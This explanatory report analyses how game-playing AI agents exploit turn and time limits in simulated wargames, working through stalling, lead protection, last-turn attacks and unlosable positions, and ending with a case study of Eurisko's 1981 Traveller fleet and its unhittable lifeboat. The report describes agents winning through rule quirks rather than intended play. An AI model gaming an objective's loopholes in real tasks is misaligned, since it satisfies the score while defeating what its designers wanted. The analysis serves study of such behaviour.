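# How game-playing AI agents exploit time and turn limits in simulated wargames

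## Simulated wargames, their end rules and what counts as a degenerate strategy

A wargame is a game that represents armed conflict. Two or more players command opposing forces on a map, a table or a screen and deal with the results. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) uses the analyst Peter Perla's definition of a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare in which no real forces operate, and in which the players' decisions shape events and are shaped by them. A simulated wargame is one that runs on formal rules, whether people move cardboard counters by hand or a computer tracks every unit.

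The hex-and-counter game is the classic form of wargame. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Palma, Santos and Dias, 2025) describes its usual components. The map is made up of hexagonal tiles, or hexes, whose terrain affects attack, defence and movement. Counters represent military units, each with an attack strength, a defence strength and a movement allowance. In a turn, a player moves units and then attacks enemies on adjacent hexes, and the rules convert the two sides' strengths into losses. Commercial rulebooks run to dozens of pages, sometimes hundreds.

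The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces the modern wargame to Prussia in the 1820s, when two officers, father and son, wrote rules for tactical manoeuvres and the chief of the general staff introduced the rules to the whole army. Hobbyists came later, and publishers have released thousands of historical wargames since the 1950s. Professional and hobby wargaming overlap. On the morning Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US Joint Staff asked Mark Herman, designer of the commercial board game *Gulf Strike*, for a wargame of the crisis. He adapted his own game, and play began five hours later.

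Professional games are used for training, analysis or, often, both. Training games give players practice in making decisions, while analytic games give their sponsors information drawn from the players' decisions. The Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit used games for both purposes between 1942 and 1945. Its staff used them to work out how U-boats were getting inside convoys, and ran courses in which escort officers played against the same tactics.

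Testing AI is the newest use. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory commissioned the survey *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020) because it hoped that programs could make wargames faster and cheaper, and perhaps discover tactics that officers had missed. Some professionals would not call a game played by programs a wargame. Under NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, people have to make the decisions, and play by an automated system counts as computer-assisted analysis. Rubel makes the same distinction. AI researchers mostly ignore it, and this report also uses the broader meaning for convenience. The distinction still matters, because an officer at a wargame knows roughly what the game is about and what would be silly in a real war, while a program may have only the rules and the score to go on.

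### How a wargame ends

A wargame, unlike a real war, has an end rule, which sets when play stops and how the players then determine the winner. Designers have a handful of standard end rules to choose from.

The simplest end rule is elimination, where play continues until one side has nothing left. Another is the capture of an objective, such as a city or an enemy base. Many wargames instead have a turn limit, after which play stops whatever the position and the players count points. Games without turns can use a limit on clock time in the same way. Under the rules that Palma and colleagues used, the side holding the larger share of the marked tiles after the final turn wins. Other designers award victory points for ground, enemy losses, one's own survivors, or all of these. Goodman and colleagues warn that reducing a military outcome to a single number can make an AI player behave in unexpected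 and implausible ways if the balance between these items is off.

A designer can also declare a tie if neither side has met its goal by the limit. In some games, an umpire decides the result. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes free adjudication, in which umpires judge results from professional experience, from rigid adjudication, in which they apply fixed rules and data. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts from the rules but may overrule them. An umpire with that much freedom can also stop the game and say which side came out ahead without counting points.

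A small invented game shows how much depends on the choice. Blue attacks and Red defends a map with one town and two villages. Each side starts with four units, and dice settle the combat. Blue moves first in every turn. A side controls a place if its units were the last to enter it, even if they have since left. After six turns Blue has three units left and Red has one. The Red unit is in the town, where it has just beaten off an assault. Blue controls both villages, though its units have left them to surround the town on three sides.

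| End rule | Result for Blue |
|---|---|
| Elimination; a tie if both sides still have units after turn 6 | Tie |
| Blue must control the town after turn 6, or Red wins | Loss |
| Points after turn 6: town 3, each village 1, each enemy loss 1 | Win, 5 to 4 |
| Points after turn 6 for places only: town 3, each village 1 | Loss, 2 to 3 |
| Larger share of the three places after turn 6 | Win, 2 to 1 |
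| Referee's judgement | Open: is the garrison doomed, or has it held long enough? |
| Elimination with no turn limit | None yet; play goes on |

The counters are in the same positions in every row, but a player who knows the end rule will play differently depending on the row. A Red player who wins by holding the town, for example, has no reason to care about the villages.

### Dominant and degenerate strategies

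In game theory, a strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the opponent does. Suppose Blue must control the town after turn 6 to win, does not yet hold it, and is about to make its last move. An assault might succeed, whereas holding back is certain to lose, so the assault is dominant by this definition.

Players also use "degenerate" loosely, for a strategy that beats nearly everything entered against it. That is a much weaker property, since it depends on which strategies were entered. Skeleton Code Machine's *What is a degenerate game state?*, an essay on board-game design, gives an example from the card game *Dominion*. Big Money, a simple strategy of buying the most expensive money or victory card one can afford, almost always beats novices, but experienced players have found many ways to beat it.

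A degenerate strategy is a legal strategy that succeeds through a quirk of the rules and bypasses what the designers built the game to represent. The standard discussion is by Salen and Zimmerman (2004), in the chapter "Breaking the Rules" of their game design textbook *Rules of Play*. They insist that a player who uses such a strategy is not cheating, because the player follows every rule and profits from a weakness in them. One of their examples is the real-time strategy game *Command and Conquer*, whose designers intended players to plan steadily and build up gradually. Players found that they could produce a group of tanks at once and destroy the enemy base before its owner had any defences.

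A strategy can be dominant without being degenerate if it is the good play that the designer hoped people would find. A degenerate strategy also need not be dominant. Skeleton Code Machine describes "turtling" in three-player conflict games, where each player sits tight and waits for the other two to weaken each other. If all three do this, nobody attacks and the wargame is reduced to waiting, but waiting does not reliably win for any of them.

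Whether a strategy is degenerate depends on what the designer intended, which makes the term hard to define precisely. Salen and Zimmerman would add that it also depends on the spirit of the game and on who is playing. When *Pac-Man* players discovered that they could memorise a route through the maze, some thought it spoiled the game and others thought it a more demanding way to play. Skeleton Code Machine tries to avoid relying on intentions, and calls a game degenerate when it turns into a simpler and different kind of game with all its rules intact. But someone still has to decide what the original game was supposed to be. Designers also have a more practical test, described in Designer Notes' *GD Column 17* (2011), which is whether the exploit displaces all other styles of play or is a fun alternative to them.

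Whether a strategy is degenerate depends largely on what the last turn represents. A Red garrison might do nothing for six turns except stay alive in the town. If turn 6 represents the arrival of a relief column, Red has done exactly what a real rearguard should do. If the game stops at turn 6 only because the session has to end, the same moves have won Red a battle that it was about to lose.

What counts as degenerate depends just as much on the game's purpose. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) calls a professional wargame unhealthy when it fails to meet its designers' objectives. By that standard, exploiting the clock may be harmless in a hobby tournament, where the objective is a contest, but ruinous in a study meant to inform a defence plan. Rubel uses the term "game artifact" for a defect of the simulation that corrupts cause and effect in the game, which makes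 the information the game produces invalid. Goodman and colleagues note, however, that analysts want strange strategies in games that explore a new weapon or concept. The analysts still need to know whether a strange strategy works because of the weapon or because of the turn limit.

### Three kinds of player

The first kind of program works from rules or building blocks that people wrote. A script is a fixed instruction, such as to take cover under fire or to attack only at certain odds. More elaborate programs search by trying many options in simulated play and keeping whichever do best. In competitions for *MicroRTS*, a stripped-down strategy game for researchers, Goodman and colleagues found that the winners tended to choose among ready-made scripts for different units. A program can also search over designs by varying the composition of a force before the battle and testing each version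 in mock fights. Eurisko did this in 1981 to design fleets for a space wargame.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning observes the state of the game, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Over many games, training adjusts its behaviour to raise the total reward. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent or an earlier version of it. OpenAI's system for the team game *Dota 2*, which beat the world champions, played 80% of its training games against itself and 20% against an older version. In addition to the reward for winning, people who knew the game added rewards for things like collecting resources. Goodman and colleagues note that self-play is harder to arrange in wargames because the two sides usually have different forces and aims, so what Blue learns to do is a poor model of how Red will play. The agent that Palma and colleagues trained by self-play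 receives, among its inputs, the current turn divided by the total number of turns, so it has the information it needs to play the last turn differently from the first.

The third kind is the language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and usually trained further to follow instructions. In the simplest set-up, nobody trains it on the wargame itself. The experimenter writes a prompt containing the rules, the situation and the available orders. The model replies in words, and another program turns the reply into moves and reports the new position. The model's information about the end of the game comes mainly from the prompt, so a single sentence about a deadline can change the conditions of the experiment. The model also draws on what it absorbed in training from histories, manuals and fiction about how wars and games are supposed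 to go.

### Four ways to exploit an end rule

On the map with the town and the two villages, any of these players could exploit an end rule, for example by stalling for a tie, which means avoiding a decision until the limit arrives. If a player wins by eliminating the other side and the game is otherwise a tie after turn 6, a Red player who is down to one unit on turn 3 has no hope of winning. Red can still tie by keeping that unit on the map for three more turns, whether by running, hiding or sitting behind walls.

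Protecting a lead looks similar, except that the player who delays is winning. Suppose Blue is ahead by 5 points to 4 after turn 4, with the same units and places as in the table. If Blue attacks the town again, it could fail and lose a unit, which would tie the score. Blue does better to move its units back to the villages and wait out the last two turns, which ends the battle for the town, presumably the point of the scenario.

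A last-turn attack works only because the game ends before the opponent can respond. In the earlier example, Blue leads 5 to 4 before Red's final move on turn 6, and the villages are empty. The Red unit leaves the town and enters a village. Red still controls the town because no Blue unit has entered it since, so with the village it wins 5 to 4. On a seventh turn, Blue would have walked into the undefended town. Goodman and colleagues, citing Rubel, describe this "last turn effect" among human players, who may gamble everything at the end although in reality they would be exposed to the enemy's next move. They consider AI agents particularly prone to it unless the designers specify the reward carefully, but they present this as a warning and give no figures.

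The remaining exploit requires a game with no binding time or turn limit. If play continues until one side is eliminated, a player can look for a position that can never be lost. Suppose the town is on an island and Blue has no boats. Red cannot win from there, but Blue cannot eliminate Red either, so the game never ends. Salen and Zimmerman describe a similar exploit in tic-tac-toe, where a player about to lose declines to move, says he is thinking, and points out that the rules set no time limit.

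## How a known last turn changes the best play

In a wargame with a known turn limit, the best move can depend on how many turns remain, which game theorists call the horizon. Even if the map looks the same, the best move forty turns before the end may differ from the best move one turn before the end. Most of the examples below are zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is always the other's loss. In these, a win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

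### Stalling

Suppose Red is the weaker side but can hide. Each turn, Blue has a 2% chance of finding Red and destroying it, so Red survives 30 turns with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. If survival is a tie, scored 0, and destruction is a loss, scored −1, hiding for the whole game has an expected score of about −0.45. Over 100 turns, the chance of survival drops to about 0.13 and the expected score to about −0.87.

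Red could instead fight a battle that it has a 20% chance of winning and an 80% chance of losing, for an expected value of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. So Red should hide in the 30-turn game and fight in the 100-turn game, even though the troops and terrain are the same in both.

More generally, if Red survives each turn with probability q, has n turns left and would win a battle with probability p, hiding is worth qⁿ − 1 and fighting is worth 2p − 1. Red should therefore hide when qⁿ > 2p. With the numbers above, hiding is better with 45 turns left, when it is worth −0.597, but fighting is better with 46, when hiding is worth −0.605. Red should hide only if it will keep hiding until the last turn. Hiding for a while and then fighting is worse than fighting at once, because each turn spent hiding risks destruction without making the battle easier.

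The inequality also shows that only the underdog, the side with less than an even chance in battle, can have a reason to stall for a tie. A short game helps the underdog in other ways too. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (2011) gives the example of a weak basketball team that has almost no chance of beating a strong one over a seven-game series but nearly a 50% chance of outscoring it in any given minute. The weak team can shorten the game by using all 24 seconds of each possession, and it should do so when it is ahead and sometimes even when it is slightly behind with plenty of time left.

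A time limit can shift the value of a zero-sum game across almost its whole range. In *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration*, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2010) analyse a guessing game between Dante and Lucifer. In one version, Lucifer secretly picks 1 or 2 each round, and Dante escapes if he guesses correctly seven times in a row. If he guesses too low, he goes back to the start, and if he guesses too high, he loses for good. With no time limit, Dante can make his escape as close to certain as he likes by playing very patiently. With a limit of a hundred million guesses, the paper's computed figures imply that his chance is at most about one in four. For versions like this, Hansen and colleagues construct a strategy for Lucifer that works simply by preventing Dante from winning quickly.

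### Protecting a lead

Suppose Blue leads by 12 points and Red can reduce that lead by at most 3 points a turn while Blue avoids battle. Red can still tie with four turns left, but with three left it can recover only 9 points, so Blue wins by avoiding battle. In general, a lead of L points is safe with n turns remaining if L > n × g, where g is the most the opponent can reduce the lead in one turn while the leader avoids battle.

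The outcome depends on the margin between the two scores. Red's final move in the town-and-villages game gained 1 point and took 1 from Blue, which shifted the margin by 2. So g was 2, and Blue's lead of 1 was not safe. Blue could have lowered g by garrisoning the villages.

A leader who accepts some risk can stop fighting much sooner than this condition allows. In *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015) modelled the score difference as a random walk, roughly a series of coin tosses between equal teams, and checked the model against more than 40,000 games. In professional basketball, a 10-point lead is 90% safe with 7.87 minutes left. The lead needed for a given level of safety grows with the square root of the time remaining, so four times as much time requires twice the lead. Leads in wargames may be less safe, since a single move can capture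 a town worth many points. Clauset and colleagues note a similar problem in American football, where a model that averages small and large scores underestimates the chance that a few large ones will overturn a lead.

The side that is behind has the opposite incentive. It should gamble, even on moves that lose points on average, because losing by ten is no worse than losing by one. McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, worked this out for a simplified game of robot soccer that lasts 120 steps. At each step the team chooses one of three plays:

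| Play | Chance of scoring | Chance of conceding | Average change in goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | −0.01 |

A team that wants the best average goal difference should choose the balanced play every time, which leads it to win 44.2% of its games, lose 44.2% and tie the rest. If it wants to win instead, it should defend when it is well ahead, attack when it is well behind and play the balanced game in between. As time runs out, it should switch at smaller and smaller score differences. With this strategy it wins about 50% of its games and loses 35%, even though it concedes more goals than it scores when it uses either the defensive or the attacking play.

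McMillen and Veloso then generated 5,000 random versions of the game in which every play was more likely to concede than to score. Maximising goals gave an average result of −0.07, while taking account of the score and the clock gave +0.20. So good use of the clock can more than make up for being the weaker team, at least against opponents like these, who never adapt their play.

### Attacking on the last turn

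In an example of the third exploit, both sides are in cover and the game is scored on points. A side that leaves cover to strike takes 3 points from the other, but on the next turn the other side can fire at the exposed attackers from its own cover and take 5 points back. Each side can either strike or fire on a given turn, but not both. A strike therefore normally nets 3 − 5 = −2 points. On the last turn, the other side has no chance to fire back, so a strike nets the full 3 points.

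If both players know which turn is last, the best play on earlier turns may change too. An analyst can check this by backward induction, which means finding the best move on the final turn, taking it as given, finding the best move on the turn before, and continuing back to the first turn.

The textbook case is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which two players who cooperate earn 5 each and two who defect earn 3 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the other player 1. Over ten rounds, mutual cooperation earns each player 50, while mutual defection earns each 30. But in round 10 neither player has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Both can foresee this in round 9, when cooperating would not change what happens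 in round 10, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that constant defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies in which neither player could gain by deviating from any point the game might reach.

The same method works for the strikes in a game limited to six turns. If neither side is exposed on turn 6, both strike. On turn 5, Red therefore expects to lose at least 3 points next turn whatever it does. If Red strikes now, Blue will fire for 5 on turn 6 instead of striking for 3, so Red loses only 2 more points than it would have anyway. Red's strike gains 3 points, for a net gain of 3 − 2 = +1, so the last-turn attack moves to turn 5.

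In this game, the incentive to strike early moves back no further than turn 5. A strike on turn 4 would gain Red 3 points, but Blue would then fire from cover for 5 points on turn 5 instead of striking for 3, so Red would lose 2 points more than it otherwise would. Because Blue stayed in cover on turn 5, it would have no exposed troops on turn 6, and Red would take 3 points that turn instead of 5. Red would end up 1 point worse off than if it had waited, so both sides do better to sit still until turn 5. If the combat rules were changed slightly so that a side had to leave cover to fire back, the calculation for turn 5 would apply equally to turns 1 to 4, and both sides would strike from the start.

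Backward induction requires each player to be sure that the other will reason correctly, even after seeing the other make moves that the argument rules out. People do not play like this at first. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, re-analysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one. Players gradually learned to cooperate up to some threshold round and defect after it, and the threshold slowly moved earlier as they gained experience. To see where this shift ends, Mao and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games each over 20 weekdays. The first defection moved earlier for about a week and then stabilised. Roughly 40% of the players kept cooperating for as long as their partners did, although it cost them money.

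A program trained by self-play can play far more games than these people did, and it has no social norms to restrain it unless training supplies them. Its cooperation might therefore unravel further than theirs did, but the human experiments cannot show whether it would.

### Random endings

The last-turn attack depends on knowing which turn is last. If the game instead continues after each turn with a known probability δ, the 5-point reply comes only when there is another turn. A strike against a side that would otherwise stay in cover then has an expected value of 3 − 5δ points, which is positive only if δ is below 0.6. For a gain of G points and a reply that takes away C points, the threshold is G/C. With a fixed limit, δ is 1 on every turn until the last, when it drops to 0.

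With a constant continuation probability δ, the game lasts δ/(1 − δ) further turns on average, which is 1.5 turns at δ = 0.6. The deterrent can therefore work in a short game, as long as the players can't foresee the last turn. Some tournaments have used random endings for this reason. The same algebra applies to a player who values each turn δ times as much as the one before it, as happens with discounting in training.

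Experimenters use random endings to imitate games that go on forever. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) tests language models in games that last at least 200 rounds, with a 0.75 probability of continuing after round 200 and after each later round. Under that rule, a strike would be worth −2 before round 200 and −0.75 from round 200 onwards, so an agent would never gain by striking.

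The probability of continuing can change from round to round, as in one version of repeated games defined in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024). For example, players might roll a die after turn 5 and need at least a 3 to continue, then at least a 4 after turn 6 and at least a 5 after turn 7.

| Turn on which Red strikes | Chance of another turn | Value of the strike, 3 − 5δ |
|---|---|---|
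| 4 or earlier | Certain | −2 |
| 5 | 4 in 6 | −0.33 |
| 6 | 3 in 6 | +0.50 |
| 7 | 2 in 6 | +1.33 |

Turn 6 is the first turn on which striking is the better move. But both players can see this from the table, and a player who expects the other to strike on turn 6 does better to strike on turn 5, for the same reason as in the six-turn game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the general point to Becker and Cudd. If the players know that the odds of continuing will fall low enough and stay there, they can identify a turn on which future turns no longer matter, and backward induction starts from that turn. A hard cap on the number of turns has a similar effect, because it creates a turn that is certain to be the last if play gets there.

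A random ending doesn't discourage stalling, and even helps it slightly. If the game stops after each turn with probability 1/30, it lasts 30 turns on average, and the hiding Red force survives to the end with probability 0.62, compared with 0.55 under a fixed limit of 30. For an average of 100 turns, the probability is 0.33 with a random ending and 0.13 with a fixed limit. Red does better with a random ending because many of the games are short, and the short games raise its chance of survival more than the long ones lower it.

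### Where the results for repeated dilemmas stop applying

A random ending does not encourage mutual restraint in a zero-sum wargame, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Most of the theory of repeated games deals with situations like the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players can gain from restraint. In those games, the threat of future retaliation sustains restraint, and a longer future makes the threat stronger. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reports that people in experiments cooperate more as the probability of another round rises.

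The main result for games without a fixed end is the folk theorem. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) gives its two conditions. Roughly, the players can sustain any average result that meets both. The result must be feasible, meaning that some mixture of moves produces it, and it must give each player at least their minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the opponent can force on them. In a dilemma, this leaves room for many outcomes, including lasting cooperation. In a zero-sum game, if the most Blue can guarantee itself is v, Red can guarantee itself −v. Since their payoffs always add up to zero, neither can get more than its guarantee. The theorem therefore allows only one result, which the players could also get by playing the game once.

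Yang and Rinard (2023), in *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games*, show that a threat can work even when the players know which round is last. In a two-round example, the row player gives up a point in round 1 because the column player would otherwise move round 2 to an equilibrium where the row player gets 1 instead of 3. The column player gets 1 in either equilibrium, so carrying out the threat wouldn't lower its payoff. This kind of threat needs two equilibria that give the threatened player different payoffs. *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) contains a short proof that all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same payoffs. Yang and Rinard also cite a standard result that if each player's equilibrium payoff is unique, every round of the repeated game is played as if it stood alone.

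The horizon still matters in a zero-sum wargame, as the examples above show, because a wargame is not the same small game repeated with the payoffs added up. Units carry their damage and positions into the next turn, and a final result of win, tie or loss is not a sum of what happened on each turn. Blue fires at exposed Red troops because that is worth 5 points immediately, not to carry out a threat meant to deter Red. A random ending can therefore discourage a last-turn attack in a zero-sum game without any understanding between the two sides, because it makes Blue likely to get the chance to fire back.

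The dilemma's logic applies again if the scoring is not zero-sum. Suppose a league awards 3 points for a win and 1 for a tie. Two players who agree to trade wins over a pair of games earn 3 points each, whereas two ties earn them 2 each. If each side is scored only on its own surviving units, both can also gain by leaving each other alone, and threats about future turns matter again.

### When no limit binds

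If a game has no turn limit and ends only by elimination, a unit that hides at a 2% risk per turn has almost no chance of surviving in the long run, because its chance of lasting n turns is 0.98ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The same is true of any constant risk above zero, whereas a unit at exactly zero risk survives indefinitely. Under a 30-turn limit this difference is small, because a unit with a 0.1% risk per turn still survives 97% of the time.

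A side with one unit that cannot be hit, like Red on its island, cannot lose, so the game can only end in its win or go on forever. If an endless game counts as a tie, that side's worst possible score is 0, even without a plan for winning.

Free repair extends this protection to units that can be hit. Suppose it takes 4 points of damage to destroy a ship, the enemy can inflict at most 3 per turn, and the owner repairs all damage between turns for free. The ship will never be destroyed, because damage never carries over. Even if the enemy can inflict more damage on other ships, those that survive the turn can withdraw and return fully repaired.

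Repair can also let a side win from a stalemate. Suppose each sortie by the repaired ships has a 2% chance of destroying an enemy that cannot repair itself, and does the ships no permanent damage. After 100 sorties, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and with no limit it approaches certainty. The numbers are the same as in the stalling example, where the small risk per turn ruined Red in a long game, but here the opponent faces that risk. The opponent can only resign or play on, and the longer it plays, the more likely it is to be destroyed.

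## Eurisko's fleets in the Traveller tournaments of 1981 and 1982

In July 1981, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, entered a tournament of the space wargame Traveller using a fleet he had designed with the help of a program called Eurisko. The fleet included small ships that ordinary enemies could not hit, and the rules let damaged ships withdraw and repair themselves any number of times. In the final, Lenat explained the consequences to his opponent, who resigned without fighting. Most information about the case comes from Lenat himself, especially his article *EURISKO* (1983).

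### A trillion credits to spend

The game was *Trillion Credit Squadron*, part of the science-fiction game *Traveller*. Before the tournament starts, each player has a trillion credits (roughly a trillion dollars) to spend on a fleet. For every ship, the player chooses the weapons and the amount of armour, fuel and engine power. Lenat counted about 50 such decisions per ship, with perhaps ten options for each, which makes some 10⁵⁰ possible ships. A fleet may contain up to 100 ships.

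Players have much less to decide once the fighting starts. Munn, Clark and colleagues note in *HG Starships*, a 1995 online discussion among players, that an admiral mostly chooses which ships stand in the battle line, which wait in reserve and what each weapon fires at. Fleet design therefore settles most battles. The game's designers had run a mathematical model of it and concluded that the best fleet would have about 20 very large ships. Most entrants brought similar fleets, and Lenat gave Eurisko one as its starting point.

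Eurisko was a general discovery program that Lenat also used on mathematics and chip design. It worked with concepts and heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what is worth trying. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to prepare it for the tournament, including "armour", "agility" and "two-person game". The entry for one weapon, the energy gun, is dated 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament. According to Lenat, nobody connected with the program had ever played the game or seen anyone play it.

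Eurisko began each trial by changing a fleet, for instance the number or size of its ships. It discarded any design that broke the game's rules, then simulated a battle between two fleets. It then listed the differences between them and proposed several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winner's design. It checked these rules against its records of earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it built new fleets that each followed one of the rules and broke the others, and simulated those battles too. It used the successful rules to guide later changes to the fleet.

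The program also kept a score for each concept, from 0 to 1,000. The energy gun started at 500, but its score fell to 100 over dozens of simulated battles, which showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns.

Lenat reports 1,300 hours of processor time on Xerox workstations. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a profile that draws on an interview with Lenat, gives the number of battles as about 10,000. The two figures are reasonably consistent, since they imply an average of just under 8 minutes per battle, and a battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. However, Lenat's total may include some work for the 1982 tournament.

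About every 12 hours of machine time, usually in the morning, he deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. At that rate, he would have stepped in about a hundred times during those hours.

Lenat added three heuristics for stopping the battles that the program ran overnight. One checked whether the battle was over, one tried to project the outcome, and one looked for endless loops. They worked partly by comparing the two sides' strengths from round to round. If one side was always ahead and its advantage kept growing, the program could name the winner early. If the strengths stayed about the same for several rounds, it could treat the battle as an endless loop and call it a draw.

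### Ninety-six ships against twenty

The changes to the fleet were random at first, but patterns soon appeared. Fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships, and heavy armour, even though the armour reduced agility. One general heuristic that emerged was to choose a value near the extreme but not at it. The final fleet had 96 ships out of a permitted 100, and its main ships had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum.

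A hobby magazine later printed the whole fleet, and one of the players in the 1995 discussion posted a list of the ships. The roles in the table come partly from *Note to Self* (2025), a blogger's reconstruction of the tournament.

| Class | Number | Tons each | List price each, billion credits | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 13.0 | Armoured missile ship, the main battle line |
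| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 17.6 | Tender for fuel tanks and small craft |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 22.3 | Unclear; carries a large meson gun |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 27.8 | Killer of enemy lifeboats |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 0.9 | Lifeboat, very hard to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0.1 | Unclear; possibly a way to use up the budget |

At these list prices, the fleet costs about 1.23 trillion credits, which is over budget. But *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, a forum thread in which players rebuilt the main ship from the rules, prices each ship at 80% of its list price and adds a design fee of 21% for each class. Applying this pricing to all six classes gives a total of 0.999 trillion credits, so the list is probably right.

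Lenat describes a typical battle against 20 large ships. In the first exchange of fire, the large ships sank about 15 of his and lost about 5, which left 15 large ships against 81 of his. The count was 11 against 70 after the second exchange and 1 against 46 after the fourth. The fifth exchange finished the battle.

In *Eurisko and TCS*, a forum thread about the two tournaments, Pete attributes this result to Lanchester's law, a formula from military theory in which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers if every unit can fire at any enemy. Lenat's figures allow a rough check. If the specialist ships stayed out of the line, as he says they could, 75 ships sank 5 enemies in the first exchange, or 1 for every 15 ships. The 20 large ships sank 15, or 3 for every 4 ships, so each was about 11 times as effective. But Lenat had 3.75 times as many ships in the line, and the square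 of 3.75 is about 14, so his advantage in numbers slightly outweighed his disadvantage in quality. The result did not depend on how the game ended, and Lenat would have won the same battle under a ten-turn limit.

Other features of the fleet exploited quirks in the damage rules. A hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a ship with 370 people aboard dropped to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first such hit still left enough crew. Most ships also carried a single laser that was useless in combat but could absorb a hit that would otherwise have damaged something important.

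The fleet's fuel supply did depend on the game ending with the battle. The ships carried much of their fuel in drop tanks, which they could jettison to gain speed. A player in the discussion by Munn and colleagues noticed that none of the ships could make an interstellar jump without its tanks. An enemy could shoot the tanks off, retreat and wait 30 days for the whole fleet to run out of fuel. The player conceded that this did not matter in a one-off tournament battle. Like a last-turn attack, the drop tanks had a drawback that would have mattered only after play had stopped.

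Players still argue about whether the tanks were fair. One contributor to Pete's thread calls them an abuse that should have disqualified the fleet. Another quotes the printed conditions and points out that they required the squadron to be able to jump a certain distance, but not to be able to leave afterwards.

### The lifeboat

Eurisko came across the unhittable ship by accident. In one simulated battle, a bad fleet lost everything except a lifeboat, which was so small and agile that none of the enemy's weapons could hit it. The winning side failed round after round to finish the battle.

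Lenat's method for detecting endless loops probably explains why the lifeboat did well. If a battle counted as a draw once strengths stayed the same for several rounds, a nearly destroyed fleet could avoid a loss. Lenat does not state this, but it follows from the heuristics he describes. If he had stopped every simulated battle after 30 rounds and counted the surviving ships, the same fleet would have lost heavily, and the results would have given no grounds for keeping the lifeboat.

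The program turned the accident into a design rule that the fleet should include one such ship. A more general rule then led it to search for a ship that could destroy this one. It found a slow ship with the best available guidance computer and one enormous accelerator weapon. Players usually ignored this weapon because its broad beam did nothing to heavily armoured ships, but it was very easy to aim. Any normal warship would have destroyed such a ship quickly, so it was worth having only if the enemy had brought lifeboats too. Nobody had, and Lenat writes that he was a little disappointed to find no other "stalemate guarantors" at the tournament.

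The seven Wasps, lifeboats meant as a safeguard, account for only about half a percent of the fleet's list price. The three Quellers, included to destroy enemy lifeboats, account for about 7%.

### The final of 1981

The tournament took place in San Mateo, California, over the Fourth of July weekend. It had six knockout rounds, and each winner's fleet returned to its original state before the next round. Lenat won his first battle, and his second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. Later opponents gave up in the first or second round of combat. Most battles took two to four hours, but most of Lenat's took a few minutes.

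The finalist was a harder opponent because his ships were much like Lenat's main ships, with heavy armour, few large weapons and little agility. Lenat could not count on winning an exchange of fire, but the finalist had no fast ships and nothing designed to kill them.

Lenat told an opponent what he would do if the battle went badly for Eurisko's fleet. He would leave only a fast ship in the front line, withdraw and repair all the others, then bring them back, in effect starting the battle again. He could do this as many times as he liked, and would let a battle run to its end only if he was winning. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

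The threat was strong because only one player could carry it out. Even if the finalist could also repair his ships during a pause, he had nothing to hide them behind when he was losing.

Nobody played out this stalemate, so there is no proof that it would have worked. Lenat says only that no "reasonable" enemy ship could hit the lifeboat. In a 2024 forum discussion, Spinward Flow and other players disagree about how safe it was. One argues that the trick would fail against a few large missile batteries or particle accelerators, which would soon bring down the screening ship. But the finalist had few large weapons, so he might not have been able to break the stalemate this way.

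It is also unclear what the referee would have done. Pete thinks the referee should have disallowed the tactic and made the two fleets fight. Referees at these tournaments sometimes settled unfinished games by counting the remaining ships, but they did not always count the same ones. A count might have favored Lenat because his withdrawn ships would still have been in his fleet. Although the written rules allowed the battle to go on forever, it would have had to stop when the convention ended.

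### What the organisers changed

Lenat reports that the tournament directors were chagrined at the result and changed the rules for later years to remove the oddities Eurisko had found. His one example is a ban on repairing damaged ships. A lifeboat could still survive indefinitely, but a fleet that withdrew behind it would return just as damaged. Lenat writes that this made the lifeboat's usefulness negligible.

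*Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft in Lenat's computer files at Stanford, gives more detail on what the organisers were considering. It sets out 15 proposals by Housman, who ran some of the tournament play, and includes initialled comments from two readers. The file is dated 4 February 1982, five months before the next tournament.

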